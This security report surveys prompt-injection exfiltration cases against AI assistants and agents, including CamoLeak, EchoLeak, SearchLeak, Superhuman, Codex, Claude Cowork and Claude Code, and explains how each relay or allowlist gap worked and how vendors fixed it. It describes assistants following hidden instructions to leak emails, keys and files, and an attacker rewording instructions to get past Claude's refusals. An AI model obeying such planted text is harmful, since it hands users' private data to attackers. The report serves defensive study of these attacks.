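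After PipeLeak, Salesforce had made confirmation the default for email actions. But an agent that could post to Slack without confirmation could still send messages that no employee had checked. A company reviewing its own agents would do better to list every tool that can deliver text to someone, not only the email tools.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that Salesforce fixed the redaction flaw on 18 August and that this remedied the issues. Antipov and 三村 give a longer timeline, in which that fix was confirmed on 19 August and clearer labels on Slack messages were confirmed on 20 August. The last change, which makes the agent ask for approval before it posts to Slack, was in place by 21 September. Agents that used the Slack tool could therefore apparently still post without approval for a month after the data leak had been closed.

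### Severity scores and public notices

Salesforce and Microsoft host these platforms and can change them for all customers at once, so customers rely on public notices mainly to learn whether data might have leaked before the fix.

| Leak | Made public | Repair | Severity score or CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | 25 September 2025 | Domain recovered; Trusted URLs enforced from 8 September 2025 | 9.4, published by Noma |
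| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Confirmation of email actions by default | No CVE at disclosure |
| ShareLeak | CVE record in January 2026, Capsule's report in April | Microsoft's fix on 15 January 2026 | 7.5, with a CVE |
| SalesBleed | 24 September 2026 | Redaction fixed on 18 August 2026, Slack approval by 21 September | No CVE |

The scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The gap between ForcedLeak's and ShareLeak's scores doesn't show that Salesforce's flaw was much worse. ShareLeak's score reflects an attack over the internet that requires no account and exposes confidential data, but doesn't alter anything or interrupt the service. In the version of CVSS that Microsoft used, such a flaw can score at most 7.5 if its effects stay within one system. Microsoft separately labeled ShareLeak's severity "critical".

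Noma's ForcedLeak demonstration also only read data, but its report lists changes to customer records among the possible consequences, which may explain part of the higher score.

Salesforce had issued neither a CVE nor a public advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule's findings appeared, according to Claw Times. 三村 reports no CVE for SalesBleed and no known abuse of it. A company that learned of these leaks only from the press would have to search its own records for evidence. The planted lead is a good place to start, because it stays in the database unless someone deletes it. After ForcedLeak, Noma advised customers to search all their leads for unusual instructions or formatting. This search can also find failed attempts, but it depends on recognising the attacker's text, which in Noma's test looked much like a customer's list of questions.

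## Images relayed by the vendor's own servers: GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot

GitHub and Microsoft run servers that fetch outside content for their users, much as Slack's servers fetched the link previews in the SalesBleed case. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used these servers to extract private data from GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant on GitHub's website, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Both products had a Content Security Policy (CSP) that let the browser load images only from approved domains. In each attack, the browser contacted an approved domain, and a server there contacted the attacker.

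### Why GitHub fetches outside images itself

GitHub users can include images from other websites in comments and readmes. This used to trigger browser warnings on GitHub's encrypted pages when an image loaded over an unencrypted connection. GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention Phase 3* describes how the company solved this by rewriting each image's address so that the browser requested the image from GitHub, and a GitHub server fetched it from the outside site.

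GitHub named this image proxy Camo. At first Camo handled only pictures from unencrypted sites, but GitHub's *Proxying User Images* (2014) announced that it would fetch the rest too. GitHub's first reason was privacy. Without a proxy, the operator of the outside server can see details of each viewer's browser. Camo fetches the picture itself, so that server receives a request only from GitHub. GitHub also expected its pages to load faster.

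Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed, because a proxy that fetches any address for anyone is easy to misuse. According to *camo*, GitHub's description published with the program's code, the signatures let GitHub clear stored copies, ban images and limit traffic. The signatures later became part of GitHub's defence against data theft.

### A signature on every address

A Camo address consists of Camo's domain name, a signature, and the outside picture's address in encoded form. GitHub computes the signature from the outside address and a secret key, using a function called an HMAC (GitHub, 2017). If someone changes one character of the outside address, the signature no longer matches, and nobody without the key can calculate the right one. When a browser requests a picture, Camo fetches it only if the signature is valid.

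GitHub had asked the security firm Cure53 what an attacker could do after finding a way to insert content into a GitHub page. GitHub's CSP at the time allowed images from Gravatar, a service that supplies profile pictures. Cure53 found that a website could give Gravatar the address of a substitute picture, which Gravatar's proxy would fetch if a user had no profile picture. An attacker could use this to make the browser send text from the page to Gravatar, whose proxy would pass it to the attacker's server. Cure53 also found that the text could leak through Google Analytics, a service for counting website visitors, which would record it in the attacker's account.

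GitHub removed both services from its list of image domains and began routing Gravatar's pictures through Camo. It reasoned that an attacker could not insert a working Camo address "unless you know the entire URL before it was injected". In Cure53's attacks, the browser copied secret text from the page into the image's address. The attacker couldn't know that text beforehand, so couldn't have obtained a signature for the resulting address.

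This reasoning holds as long as the secret is part of the address. But GitHub will sign the address of almost any outside image in a comment or readme, including one on an attacker's server. The signature shows that GitHub produced the Camo address, but not that the image's owner is trustworthy.

### CamoLeak: private text spelled in pictures

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found a way to leak data through Camo, GitHub's image proxy, using image addresses that GitHub had signed in advance. A year earlier, GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from loading images from unknown domains, but it still allowed Camo's domain because it was GitHub's own.

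Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack in which the attacker opens a pull request and hides instructions in an HTML comment in its description, the same hiding place that Guan used in Comment and Control. The repository's owner receives the usual notification, but it doesn't show the hidden text, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*. Another user then views the pull request and asks Copilot Chat to explain it. The assistant also reads the hidden instructions, and it can read every private repository that this user can.

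Mayraz first made the assistant put private data into a link. This worked, but only if the victim clicked the link. An image would have needed no click, but the CSP blocked images from his own server, and the assistant had no key to sign a new Camo address.

So Mayraz collected the signatures beforehand. He set up a server that answered every request with a transparent pixel, chose one address on it for each letter and symbol, and had GitHub convert them all into signed Camo addresses. The hidden instructions listed these signed addresses and told the assistant to spell out the private text in pictures. To spell "cab", the assistant would include the pictures for c, a and b, in that order. The browser would request them from Camo, which would find the signatures valid and fetch each picture from Mayraz's server, where the log would show c, a, b.

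These addresses were the same for every victim and contained no private data. Mayraz worked out the private text from the sequence of addresses the browser loaded. GitHub's 2017 reasoning did not cover this, because injected HTML can only copy text into an address, whereas a language model can read a secret and choose images to match it.

The victim's browser contacted only GitHub, whose Camo proxy sent the requests to Mayraz's server. The proxy hid the victim's browser details from that server, as it was designed to do, but its requests still delivered the victim's data.

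Caching could have left gaps in the stolen text. If Camo or the browser had stored the image for "e", a second "e" would have produced no new request to Mayraz's server. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols contains only about 30 different symbols on average, so about ten characters would have been lost. Mayraz avoided this by having the assistant vary each request slightly.

In his demonstrations, he obtained the description of an unfixed vulnerability from an issue in a private project. He also had the assistant search a victim's code for access keys to Amazon's cloud service and send him the result.

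### How much each request carries

The amount of data in one request depends on how many addresses the attacker has prepared. With N addresses, each request identifies one of N possibilities and so carries log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For example, 64 addresses give log₂ 64 = 6 bits per request.

Suppose a key has 40 characters, and each can be any of 64 symbols. The key then contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits, and the browser has to make 40 requests to leak it. A larger set of addresses reduces the number of requests only slowly, because doubling the set adds one bit to each request. The last column of the table uses the length of the Camo address that GitHub printed as an example in 2017, about 200 characters.

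| Prepared addresses | Bits per request | Requests for the 40-character key | Length of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 240 | 400 characters |
| 16 | 4 | 60 | 3,200 characters |
| 64 | 6 | 40 | 12,800 characters |
| 4,096 | 12 | 20 | About 820,000 characters |

A set of 64 addresses fits into a long pull request description. A set of 4,096 would be longer than most novels, and the assistant would have to find the right entry each time. One address per symbol is therefore close to the practical choice.

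The assistant also has to write out each address in full. At 200 characters each, the addresses of the 40 pictures for the key take up 8,000 characters of its answer. An attacker with a short domain name could shorten them, but in GitHub's example Camo's own name and the signature alone take up 76 characters. If the assistant gets one character of the signature wrong, Camo won't fetch the picture and that symbol is lost.

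This method is practical for a short string such as a key, but not for a whole repository. It needs one image request per character, so even a 500-character paragraph takes 500 requests. A small project with a million characters of code would take a million requests, 25,000 times as many as the key, and the assistant would have to write at least 76 million characters of image addresses.

The limit protects source code in bulk much better than the most valuable items in the code. The assistant can search the code, as it did for the Amazon keys, so the attacker needs to extract only what the assistant finds. BlackFog, a security company, makes the same point about short, valuable strings. Researchers found a similar character-by-character leak through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

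BlackFog also writes that the traffic was indistinguishable from ordinary image loading. Each request was, but a chat answer with 40 invisible images from one outside server is unusual. Camo handled every one of those requests, so GitHub could have looked for such bursts, though a strict limit might have caused problems for readmes that legitimately contain dozens of small images.

The same method could in principle defeat other safeguards that approve complete addresses in advance, such as OpenAI's index of public addresses. If an attacker got a page for each symbol into such an index, the order of visits could still reveal the secret.

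### GitHub's repair and a mistaken CVE number

Mayraz reported the flaw through HackerOne, a service that passes security reports to companies. GitHub told him on 14 August 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Legit Security says that GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat completely, while SecurityWeek describes the change as a ban on using Camo to leak sensitive user data. These descriptions are compatible, since a chat without images doesn't cause the browser to contact Camo.

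Legit Security published the attack in October and rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) lists coverage from 8 October.

Some later accounts, including one by the software vendor MintMCP, mistakenly attach the identifier CVE-2025-59145 to CamoLeak. NVD's *CVE-2025-59145 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes malicious code in color-name, a small software package that lists the names of colours. An attacker took over a package publisher's account and added code to steal cryptocurrency. The CVE programme's own record, MITRE's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), describes the same malware and scores it 8.8. A company that looked up the number to check its exposure to CamoLeak would find advice about updating the colour package. Legit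 Security's account gives no CVE number for CamoLeak.

Turning off images removes harmless ones too, but it is a good fix for a chat assistant. It blocks leaks through images however the attacker words the instructions or arranges the addresses, and most answers about code don't need pictures. The assistant can still follow hidden instructions that don't require images, such as those Mayraz used to make Copilot Chat recommend a malicious software package to another user.

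GitHub could not use the same repair for Camo as a whole, because people need to include pictures in readmes and comments. It could instead fetch each picture once, when it signs the picture's address, and always show that stored copy. Later views would then send nothing to an attacker's server. But some pictures have to change, such as a badge that shows whether a project's latest tests passed. GitHub's documentation explains how owners of such pictures can stop Camo from showing an old copy, and a proxy has to contact the outside server again to check for a new version.

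### EchoLeak: an email and a Teams service

Microsoft's relays were easier for attackers to use than Camo because they fetched addresses that the attacker's instructions had just produced. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported the first case to Microsoft in January 2025. Itay Ravia, who now leads the group at Cato Networks, named it EchoLeak.

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a user's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and it gives the model whatever seems relevant to the user's question. Anyone who can email the user can therefore put text in front of the model. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the email has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it. The researchers wrote a long email that covered several common office topics, such as leave and new-employee training,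 and repeated their instructions to the model under each. When the user later asked about one of those topics, the assistant retrieved part of the email, picked out the most sensitive information in its context, and put it in the address of an image.

The attack had to get past three defences. Microsoft's classifier, a program that looks for prompt injections, missed this one because the email read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI. The second defence, software that removed outside links from answers, did not recognise some of Markdown's less common ways of writing a link or image, a gap much like the one in SalesBleed. The third was a CSP for the Copilot page with about thirty entries, most of them domains belonging to Microsoft services.

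The CSP stopped the browser from loading the image from the researchers' server, so the researchers looked for a service the CSP allowed that would contact their server for them. They first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found one in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as a preview service that accepted an outside address as part of a request and fetched whatever was there. The browser sent the image request to Teams, which the CSP allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the researchers' server.

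Ravia writes that no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the theft. He calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application because the victim doesn't have to direct the assistant to the attacker's text. As in SalesBleed, though, someone still has to ask the assistant for something. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's post, calls the attack an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Stealing data through an image was old by then, but an attack that starts with an ordinary email and is triggered by an ordinary question is easier to use against a chosen person.

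Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. Aim Security told SC Media that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers had nothing to install.

Published descriptions of the fix mostly cover changes to what reaches the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some cases, and began stripping images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming content. These changes make the attack harder to repeat by email, but they would not stop an allowed service from relaying an image request that arose another way. It is unclear whether Microsoft also changed the Teams service.

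### SearchLeak: Bing's search by image

The CSP that Aim Labs reproduced in 2025 also listed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A year later, Varonis Threat Labs used Bing as the relay in a new attack on the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes three flaws that together let an attacker steal data after one click.

The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own website, which a filter for suspicious links would probably allow. A link to Copilot's search page can include search text, so that the page opens with the results. Copilot treated that text as instructions as well as search terms, so the attacker didn't need to plant anything in the victim's mailbox. The victim only had to follow the link, and Copilot would search their email and put what it found into an image address.

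Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web page code in an answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers while it is still writing them, so the page briefly contained a real image. The browser requested that image immediately, which sent the data out before the safeguard ran.

The CSP was in force at that moment and would have blocked a request to the attacker's domain, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing lets people search with a picture by supplying the picture's address, which Bing's servers then fetch for analysis. The image address in Copilot's answer pointed to this feature and gave it the address of a picture on the attacker's server, with the stolen text included in the picture's address. When Bing requested the picture, the attacker could read the text in the server's log.

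Security specialists call this kind of weakness server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send a request the attacker has chosen. Taler notes that it is more than a decade old. It closely resembles the Gravatar leak that Cure53 had shown GitHub by 2017.

In Varonis's example, the stolen text was the subject line of an email containing a security code. Many services send such codes to verify sign-ins, so a thief who reads one quickly enough may get into another account. Copilot could also search the victim's calendar and files, and Taler lists salary information and acquisition plans among an attacker's possible targets.

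OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) dates the disclosure to 15 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Microsoft had assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical on its own scale. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems and that there was no known exploitation.

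The accounts of the fix don't identify which of the three flaws Microsoft repaired. Taler found that the attack needed all three, so repairing any one would have stopped it. Some repairs would protect better than others against later attacks. If Copilot stopped obeying text in links, an attacker could still try putting instructions in an email, as in EchoLeak. If the page turned code into plain text from the start, it would stop this kind of image leak wherever the instructions came from. Taler recommends that second change to anyone who displays a model's answers as it writes them.

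### What a signature adds to an allowlist

In all three cases the CSP was active and the browser complied with it. The relays differed in what they were willing to fetch.

| | CamoLeak | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image policy in force | GitHub's own domains | About thirty entries, mostly Microsoft services | A list that included Bing |
| Service that relayed the request | Camo | A Teams preview service | Bing's search by image |
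| Addresses the relay would fetch | Only those that GitHub had signed | New addresses containing stolen data | New addresses containing stolen data |
| Requests for a 40-character key | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair | No images in Copilot Chat | Fix on Microsoft's servers, reportedly including limits on outside content | Fix on Microsoft's servers, details not published |

Camo's signature made the leak considerably harder but didn't prevent it. Mayraz had to prepare an address for every symbol, and the assistant had to copy dozens of long addresses without a mistake. The Teams and Bing relays, by contrast, could carry a whole key or subject line in one request. A CSP that allows such a relay gives little protection against image leaks, because the browser can reach any server on the internet through the relay.

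Taler advises companies to search their lists for domains with a service that fetches addresses supplied by users. This is hard for an entry that covers all of Bing or Teams, because the company has to know every feature on the domain, including any that another department adds later. It is safer to keep pictures on a domain that does nothing else and to list only that one. Checking who owns each domain would have revealed the expired registration in ForcedLeak, but it would not have helped here because Microsoft owned both services.

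## Allowed domains where anyone can open an account: Google Forms, Anthropic's API and Hugging Face

Camo, Teams and Bing each passed the stolen data to a server the attacker ran. An attacker doesn't need a server if an allowed domain belongs to a service where anyone can open an account. The agent or the browser sends the data to that service, and the attacker reads it through an ordinary account.

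### A script on Google's own domain

The method dates back to at least 2023, when Google gave its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, access to users' email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how a shared document could then make Bard leak the user's conversation.

Anyone can share a Google document with someone who hasn't asked for it. Rehberger's document contained instructions for Bard to put the beginning of the conversation into the address of an image. Bard could display images, but Google's content security policy (CSP) kept the browser from loading them from his server. The policy allowed every address under two Google domains, probably so that Bard could show images from any Google service without a separate entry for each.

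Rehberger looked for a Google service that would record a request for him, and found Apps Script, which people use to write small programs that work with Google's documents, much like macros in Microsoft Office. Google runs these programs on its own domains and gives each one a web address, and the author can let anyone call it without signing in. Rehberger's script copied any text in the address into a Google document that he owned. When Bard displayed the image, the browser contacted only Google, and the conversation appeared in Rehberger's document.

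Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. He found the policy unchanged and images still loading, so he supposed that Google now filtered data out of image addresses. If he was right, Google still allowed the same domains, images and other people's scripts, and relied on recognising stolen text. In *Hacking Google Bard*, Willison wondered how well this filtering would work against variations of the attack.

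Google made a similar exception for its own domains in Colab, a website for writing and running code. Colab showed a confirmation page before opening an outside site, to protect users from links in the AI assistant's answers. Embrace The Red found in 2024 that the page didn't appear for links to Google's domains, including links to Apps Script programs. The user had to click the link in this case, but got no warning that it led to a stranger's program.

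### Superhuman and a form that fills itself in

Superhuman is an email application with an AI assistant. The security company PromptArmor examined it after Grammarly bought it. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) describes how one email could expose many others.

In the demonstration, the user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant retrieved the past hour's emails, including one from the attacker that the user had never opened. That email contained instructions in white text on a white background, although PromptArmor notes that visible text would have worked too. The attacker wrote that the user must be able to give feedback on the search results, and supplied a form for it. The assistant put the contents of the other emails into the form's URL and used that URL for an image in its answer.

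Superhuman's CSP allowed images from docs.google.com, a domain that Google Docs shares with Google Forms. A form's creator can make a link that submits prefilled answers when someone clicks it, and a browser sends the same type of request when it loads an image. When Superhuman displayed the assistant's answer, the browser therefore submitted the emails to the attacker's form, and the attacker could read them in the form's responses.

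A web convention should prevent this. A browser uses a GET request to fetch a page or an image, and usually a POST request to submit something, such as an order. A GET request isn't supposed to change anything important on the server, which is why browsers can load images without asking the user. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traces the leak to Google Forms storing data it receives in a GET request.

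Loading any image from Google could leave a user's data in Google's logs, but outsiders can't read those logs. A Google form is more dangerous because Google shows the submitted text to whoever created the form.

The form could also take a lot of text at once, whereas CamoLeak needed a separate request for every character. With one answer, PromptArmor extracted the full contents of several sensitive emails, including financial, legal and medical information. In another test, it extracted parts of more than 40 emails.

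PromptArmor doesn't give Superhuman's reason for allowing the domain. People often send each other Google documents, so an email application may well need to show pictures from them. It doesn't need the same access to surveys made by strangers, but allowing the whole domain permits both.

Superhuman received the report on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. It switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. PromptArmor praises this response, which was unusually quick. The published timeline doesn't specify what the patches changed, so it is unclear whether Superhuman removed Google's domain from the policy or dealt with the images another way.

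Removing the domain alone would not have been enough. Superhuman's assistant could also open any web page to answer questions, and PromptArmor got it to open a page on an attacker's server with inbox data in the URL. A related product, Superhuman Go, could read web pages, connect to services such as Gmail, Stripe and Jira, and load images from any server. When a user asked it for help with negative reviews, instructions on the review site made it leak quarterly financial figures from the user's email. Superhuman released further patches until 11 January 2026, the day before PromptArmor published.

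### The same form against Codex

In April 2026 PromptArmor reported that attackers could also use a Google Form to steal data through Codex, OpenAI's agent. Codex began as a tool for programmers, but an update called "Codex for Everything" added more than 90 plugins and features, many for everyday office work.

PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a user who asked Codex to sort through their email, an ordinary task for which OpenAI supplies ready-made instructions. One email came from an outsider and contained an injection. Codex then produced an image whose URL submitted the other emails, including legal correspondence, financial plans and security notifications, to the attacker's form. The user had little chance to notice the injection because Codex doesn't display emails while it reviews them.

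PromptArmor doesn't name the image domains that Codex allowed. Codex may have had no allowlist for images, so the case is weaker evidence about allowlists than Superhuman's. But the form did work in products from two unrelated companies.

OpenAI already had a safeguard that would probably have stopped a request like this if Codex had applied it to images. ChatGPT is allowed to load an address automatically only if an independent index of the web has already recorded that exact address. An address that contains the text of someone's emails is new, so it wouldn't be in the index, even though anyone can find the form itself.

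HackerOne received the report on 21 April and confirmed the flaw on 14 May. PromptArmor published its findings a week later. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, but PromptArmor doesn't say whether the fix blocks the form's domain or restricts images in general.

### Anthropic's API and a stranger's key

Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude, can receive whole files. All customers reach it at the same domain, and the key in each request identifies the account.

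In 2025 Anthropic let the code that Claude runs in its chat application make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of domains. Most were places Claude may need to install software from, such as GitHub or PyPI, a library of Python packages. Rehberger noticed that the first entry was Anthropic's own API.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, from October 2025, describes how Rehberger demonstrated data theft through Anthropic's API. He opened an Anthropic account and put its key into a document, along with instructions for Claude. When the victim asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the victim's latest conversation as a file and ran code that used the key to upload it to Rehberger's account. According to Anthropic's documentation, one upload can hold 30 megabytes, enough for many long documents, and an attacker can repeat the upload.

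The upload went to someone else's account and did not use the victim's key, so a check for unusual activity on the victim's account would have found nothing.

Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt, then failed for some time because Claude treated a key in the middle of a document as suspicious. He got past this by making the instructions look more harmless. He gives no success rate.

Rehberger reported the leak to Anthropic's reporting programme on 25 October 2025. Within an hour, Anthropic closed the ticket as out of scope, saying it concerned the model's safety. Rehberger disagreed and blamed the default network setting. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries", he wrote. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the ticket.

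Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But as Rehberger pointed out, users could easily assume that the "Package managers only" setting was safe. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, network access was on by default in certain plans, so some users had it without choosing it.

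### Two days after Cowork's release

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can use a folder on the user's computer. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can't access the rest of the real one. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes Cowork's default list of allowed domains as protection against this kind of theft, but the list included Anthropic's API.

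Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Rehberger's method also worked in Cowork. The victim had connected a folder of confidential property documents and added a file found online. The file posed as a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular task, and contained an injection in tiny white letters. When the victim asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Claude uploaded the largest file it could find, which contained loan figures and parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the file.

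Cowork never asked for approval. To see the request, the victim would have had to expand a section of the screen labelled as a running command and understand the command.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, the more capable Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after reading a malicious guide for software developers. The attack can therefore also work on a stronger model, though two successful demonstrations are too few to tell how much less often it would succeed.

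Anthropic had warned users that the preview carried unusual risks and advised them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor objects that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many keep such files. It quotes Willison's view that it is unfair to tell people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions.

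The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* asks whether Anthropic, which built Cowork in about a week and a half, gave security enough attention. But the flaw was older than Cowork. Anthropic had known about it since October and launched Cowork with the same flaw.

### How Anthropic closed the route

Anthropic couldn't take its API off the list of allowed domains, because Cowork has to contact the API to work. Anthropic explains its solution in *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) recommended on 30 May 2026.

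A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and forwards only those that carry the session token issued to that machine. Cowork can still reach the domain, but code in the machine can no longer use an attacker's key to upload files to the attacker's account. Rehberger had suggested a similar limit in October 2025.

The proxy also blocks instructions in a request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from outside. Without this block, the API might have served as a relay, as Bing did in SearchLeak. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program, so an upload with a valid key looks like normal use.

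Before this, Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could safely connect to. It now calls an entry a "capability grant", because allowing a domain makes every function on it available. Allowing the API, for example, had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. InfoQ (2026) draws the same lesson from the case.

Rehberger had trouble with Claude's refusals, so Anthropic goes too far when it also argues that training and detection couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual for the model to notice. But he did get past the refusals, and repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances. Anthropic reports that in a test of resistance to prompt injection, attacks on the later model Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The proxy, by contrast, rejects a foreign key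 no matter how many times the attacker tries.

The repair covers only part of what Cowork can reach. Pluto Security found that the proxy inspects only traffic to Anthropic's API. It doesn't decrypt traffic to GitHub and the package libraries, so it can't check which account those requests use. Rehberger had warned in 2025 that other domains on Claude's list might allow similar leaks. Anthropic has also moved MCP servers that run on the user's computer out of the virtual machine, because some of them need to work with other local programs. It treats them like any other software that a user installs, and a proxy inside the virtual machine can't inspect what they send.

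### Keys in Hugging Face's download counts

The last case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its WebFetch tool reads web pages and normally needs the user's permission to visit a site. Anthropic had approved some sites in advance so that the agent wouldn't interrupt programmers for every page of documentation. According to GitLab (2026), these sites included the Python documentation and the Model Context Protocol website.

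Like ForcedLeak, an earlier flaw in this list let an attacker use their own domain. Claude Code checked only whether a site's name began with an approved name, so an attacker could register a longer name that began the same way. Anthropic had fixed the flaw by February 2026.

Hugging Face was also on the list, probably because programmers look up AI models and their documentation there. Anyone can open an account and publish a model, and the site publicly displays how many times each model has been downloaded.

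GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advisory from June. An attacker who could get text in front of Claude Code could make it request files from the attacker's own models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted each request as a download, so the attacker could recover private data from changes in the counts without needing a server to record the requests. As with CamoLeak's pictures, only the choice of files revealed the secret, so the method suits a password or a key.

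MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of the flaw, explains that Anthropic had approved the site's whole domain. Claude Code could therefore open any page on it without asking, even if the user had restricted its tools. Files, environment variables and command output could leak this way.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, the company that reported the flaw, presented it in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that it was the third in a series of flaws. Meged attacked Claude Code's GitHub Action in Anthropic's own repository, with the default settings. He first found how to run code of his choice. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, he got secrets out through read commands that needed no approval. Anthropic closed that route too, and he turned to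 the download counts.

The fixes in Comment and Control had followed a similar pattern, blocking one command or file but leaving the agent with others. By Meged's third attack, the agent had lost its command line, but it could still send data out by reading a web page on Hugging Face.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163 of Claude Code. Standard installations update automatically, but people who update manually have to install the new version. This time Anthropic published an advisory and the flaw received a CVE number, which Guan had found lacking in the earlier cases. The severity score is 6.0 or 6.5 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. The June record lists no known exploitation.

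Neither the advisory nor the record specifies whether Anthropic removed Hugging Face from the list or kept part of it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* describes the error as approving the domain without restricting the path, so a narrower entry might have been enough. Claude Code could, for example, keep reading Hugging Face's own documentation freely but ask permission before opening anything a member of the public has uploaded.

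Malware has since sent stolen data to Hugging Face too. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the software security company JFrog found a fake AI model on Hugging Face that stole credentials from the computers of people who loaded it and uploaded them to the same site. The AI agent that built the model first ran the malicious code on its own machine, which exposed its own API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The malware didn't need a prompt injection to upload what it stole. A company whose egress filter allows Hugging Face so that staff can download models could have let those uploads out too.

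## Why filters on addresses pass these leaks, and where the cases differ

An address filter checks the name of the server receiving a request (the host) and sometimes the part of the address after it (the path). But whether a write leaks data depends on what the agent writes and who can read it, and neither is part of the address. So Copilot's firewall could work as designed while the agent published a set of keys.

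### Two comments on one host

Suppose the bicycle shop with the help desk agent also keeps code on GitHub. Its private repository is for staff, and its public one holds a booking tool that other shops use. An employee asks the agent to comment on an issue in each. Both calls go to the same host, so a rule that checks only the host can't allow the private comment without also allowing the public one. A longer or better maintained list of hosts wouldn't change this.

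The text of the comment matters too. The agent might correct a typo, or it might write a customer's home address that all the staff may see.

| What the agent writes | On the private issue | On the public issue |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to a typing error | No leak | No leak |
| Customer's home address | No leak | Leak |

Only one of the four comments is a leak. Banning public comments would stop it, but the agent could no longer answer the other shops. Barring the agent from writing customers' addresses would also work, except that staff could no longer use it to discuss a late delivery among themselves. To block only the leak, a control has to check both the text of a comment and who can read it.

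Filtering by path helps a little. When a program comments through GitHub's ordinary interface, the path contains the repository's name, so the shop could put the private repository on an allowlist and leave out the public one. Someone has to update the list whenever a repository becomes public. The method also fails with a remote MCP server, because every tool call goes to the same address and the names of the tool and the repository are in the body of the request.

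### What a filter could learn by decrypting the request

Nearly all of this traffic is encrypted, so a filter at the edge of a network can usually read the host but not the path or the body. A company can route the traffic through a proxy that decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again, but it then has to set up every machine to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy can also read the access tokens in those requests, which makes it a valuable target.

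Such a proxy can detect a key with a known format. It can also reject a token that belongs to a stranger's account, which is how Anthropic stopped the uploads from Cowork. But the request alone doesn't contain enough information for the proxy to identify ordinary text as stolen.

A proxy would have to find out who can read the object, which the request may not reveal, as in the Supabase and ServiceNow cases. It could query the service before each write, but it would need separate software for each service and permission to read the access settings. The service itself already has those settings. GitHub, for example, had a record of which repositories were public, so it could at first limit its secret scanning to calls involving those.

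The proxy would also have to know where the text came from. It could compare each comment with the company's private files, which would catch a copied paragraph. But a model can just as easily summarise or translate the paragraph, which may leave no matching words.

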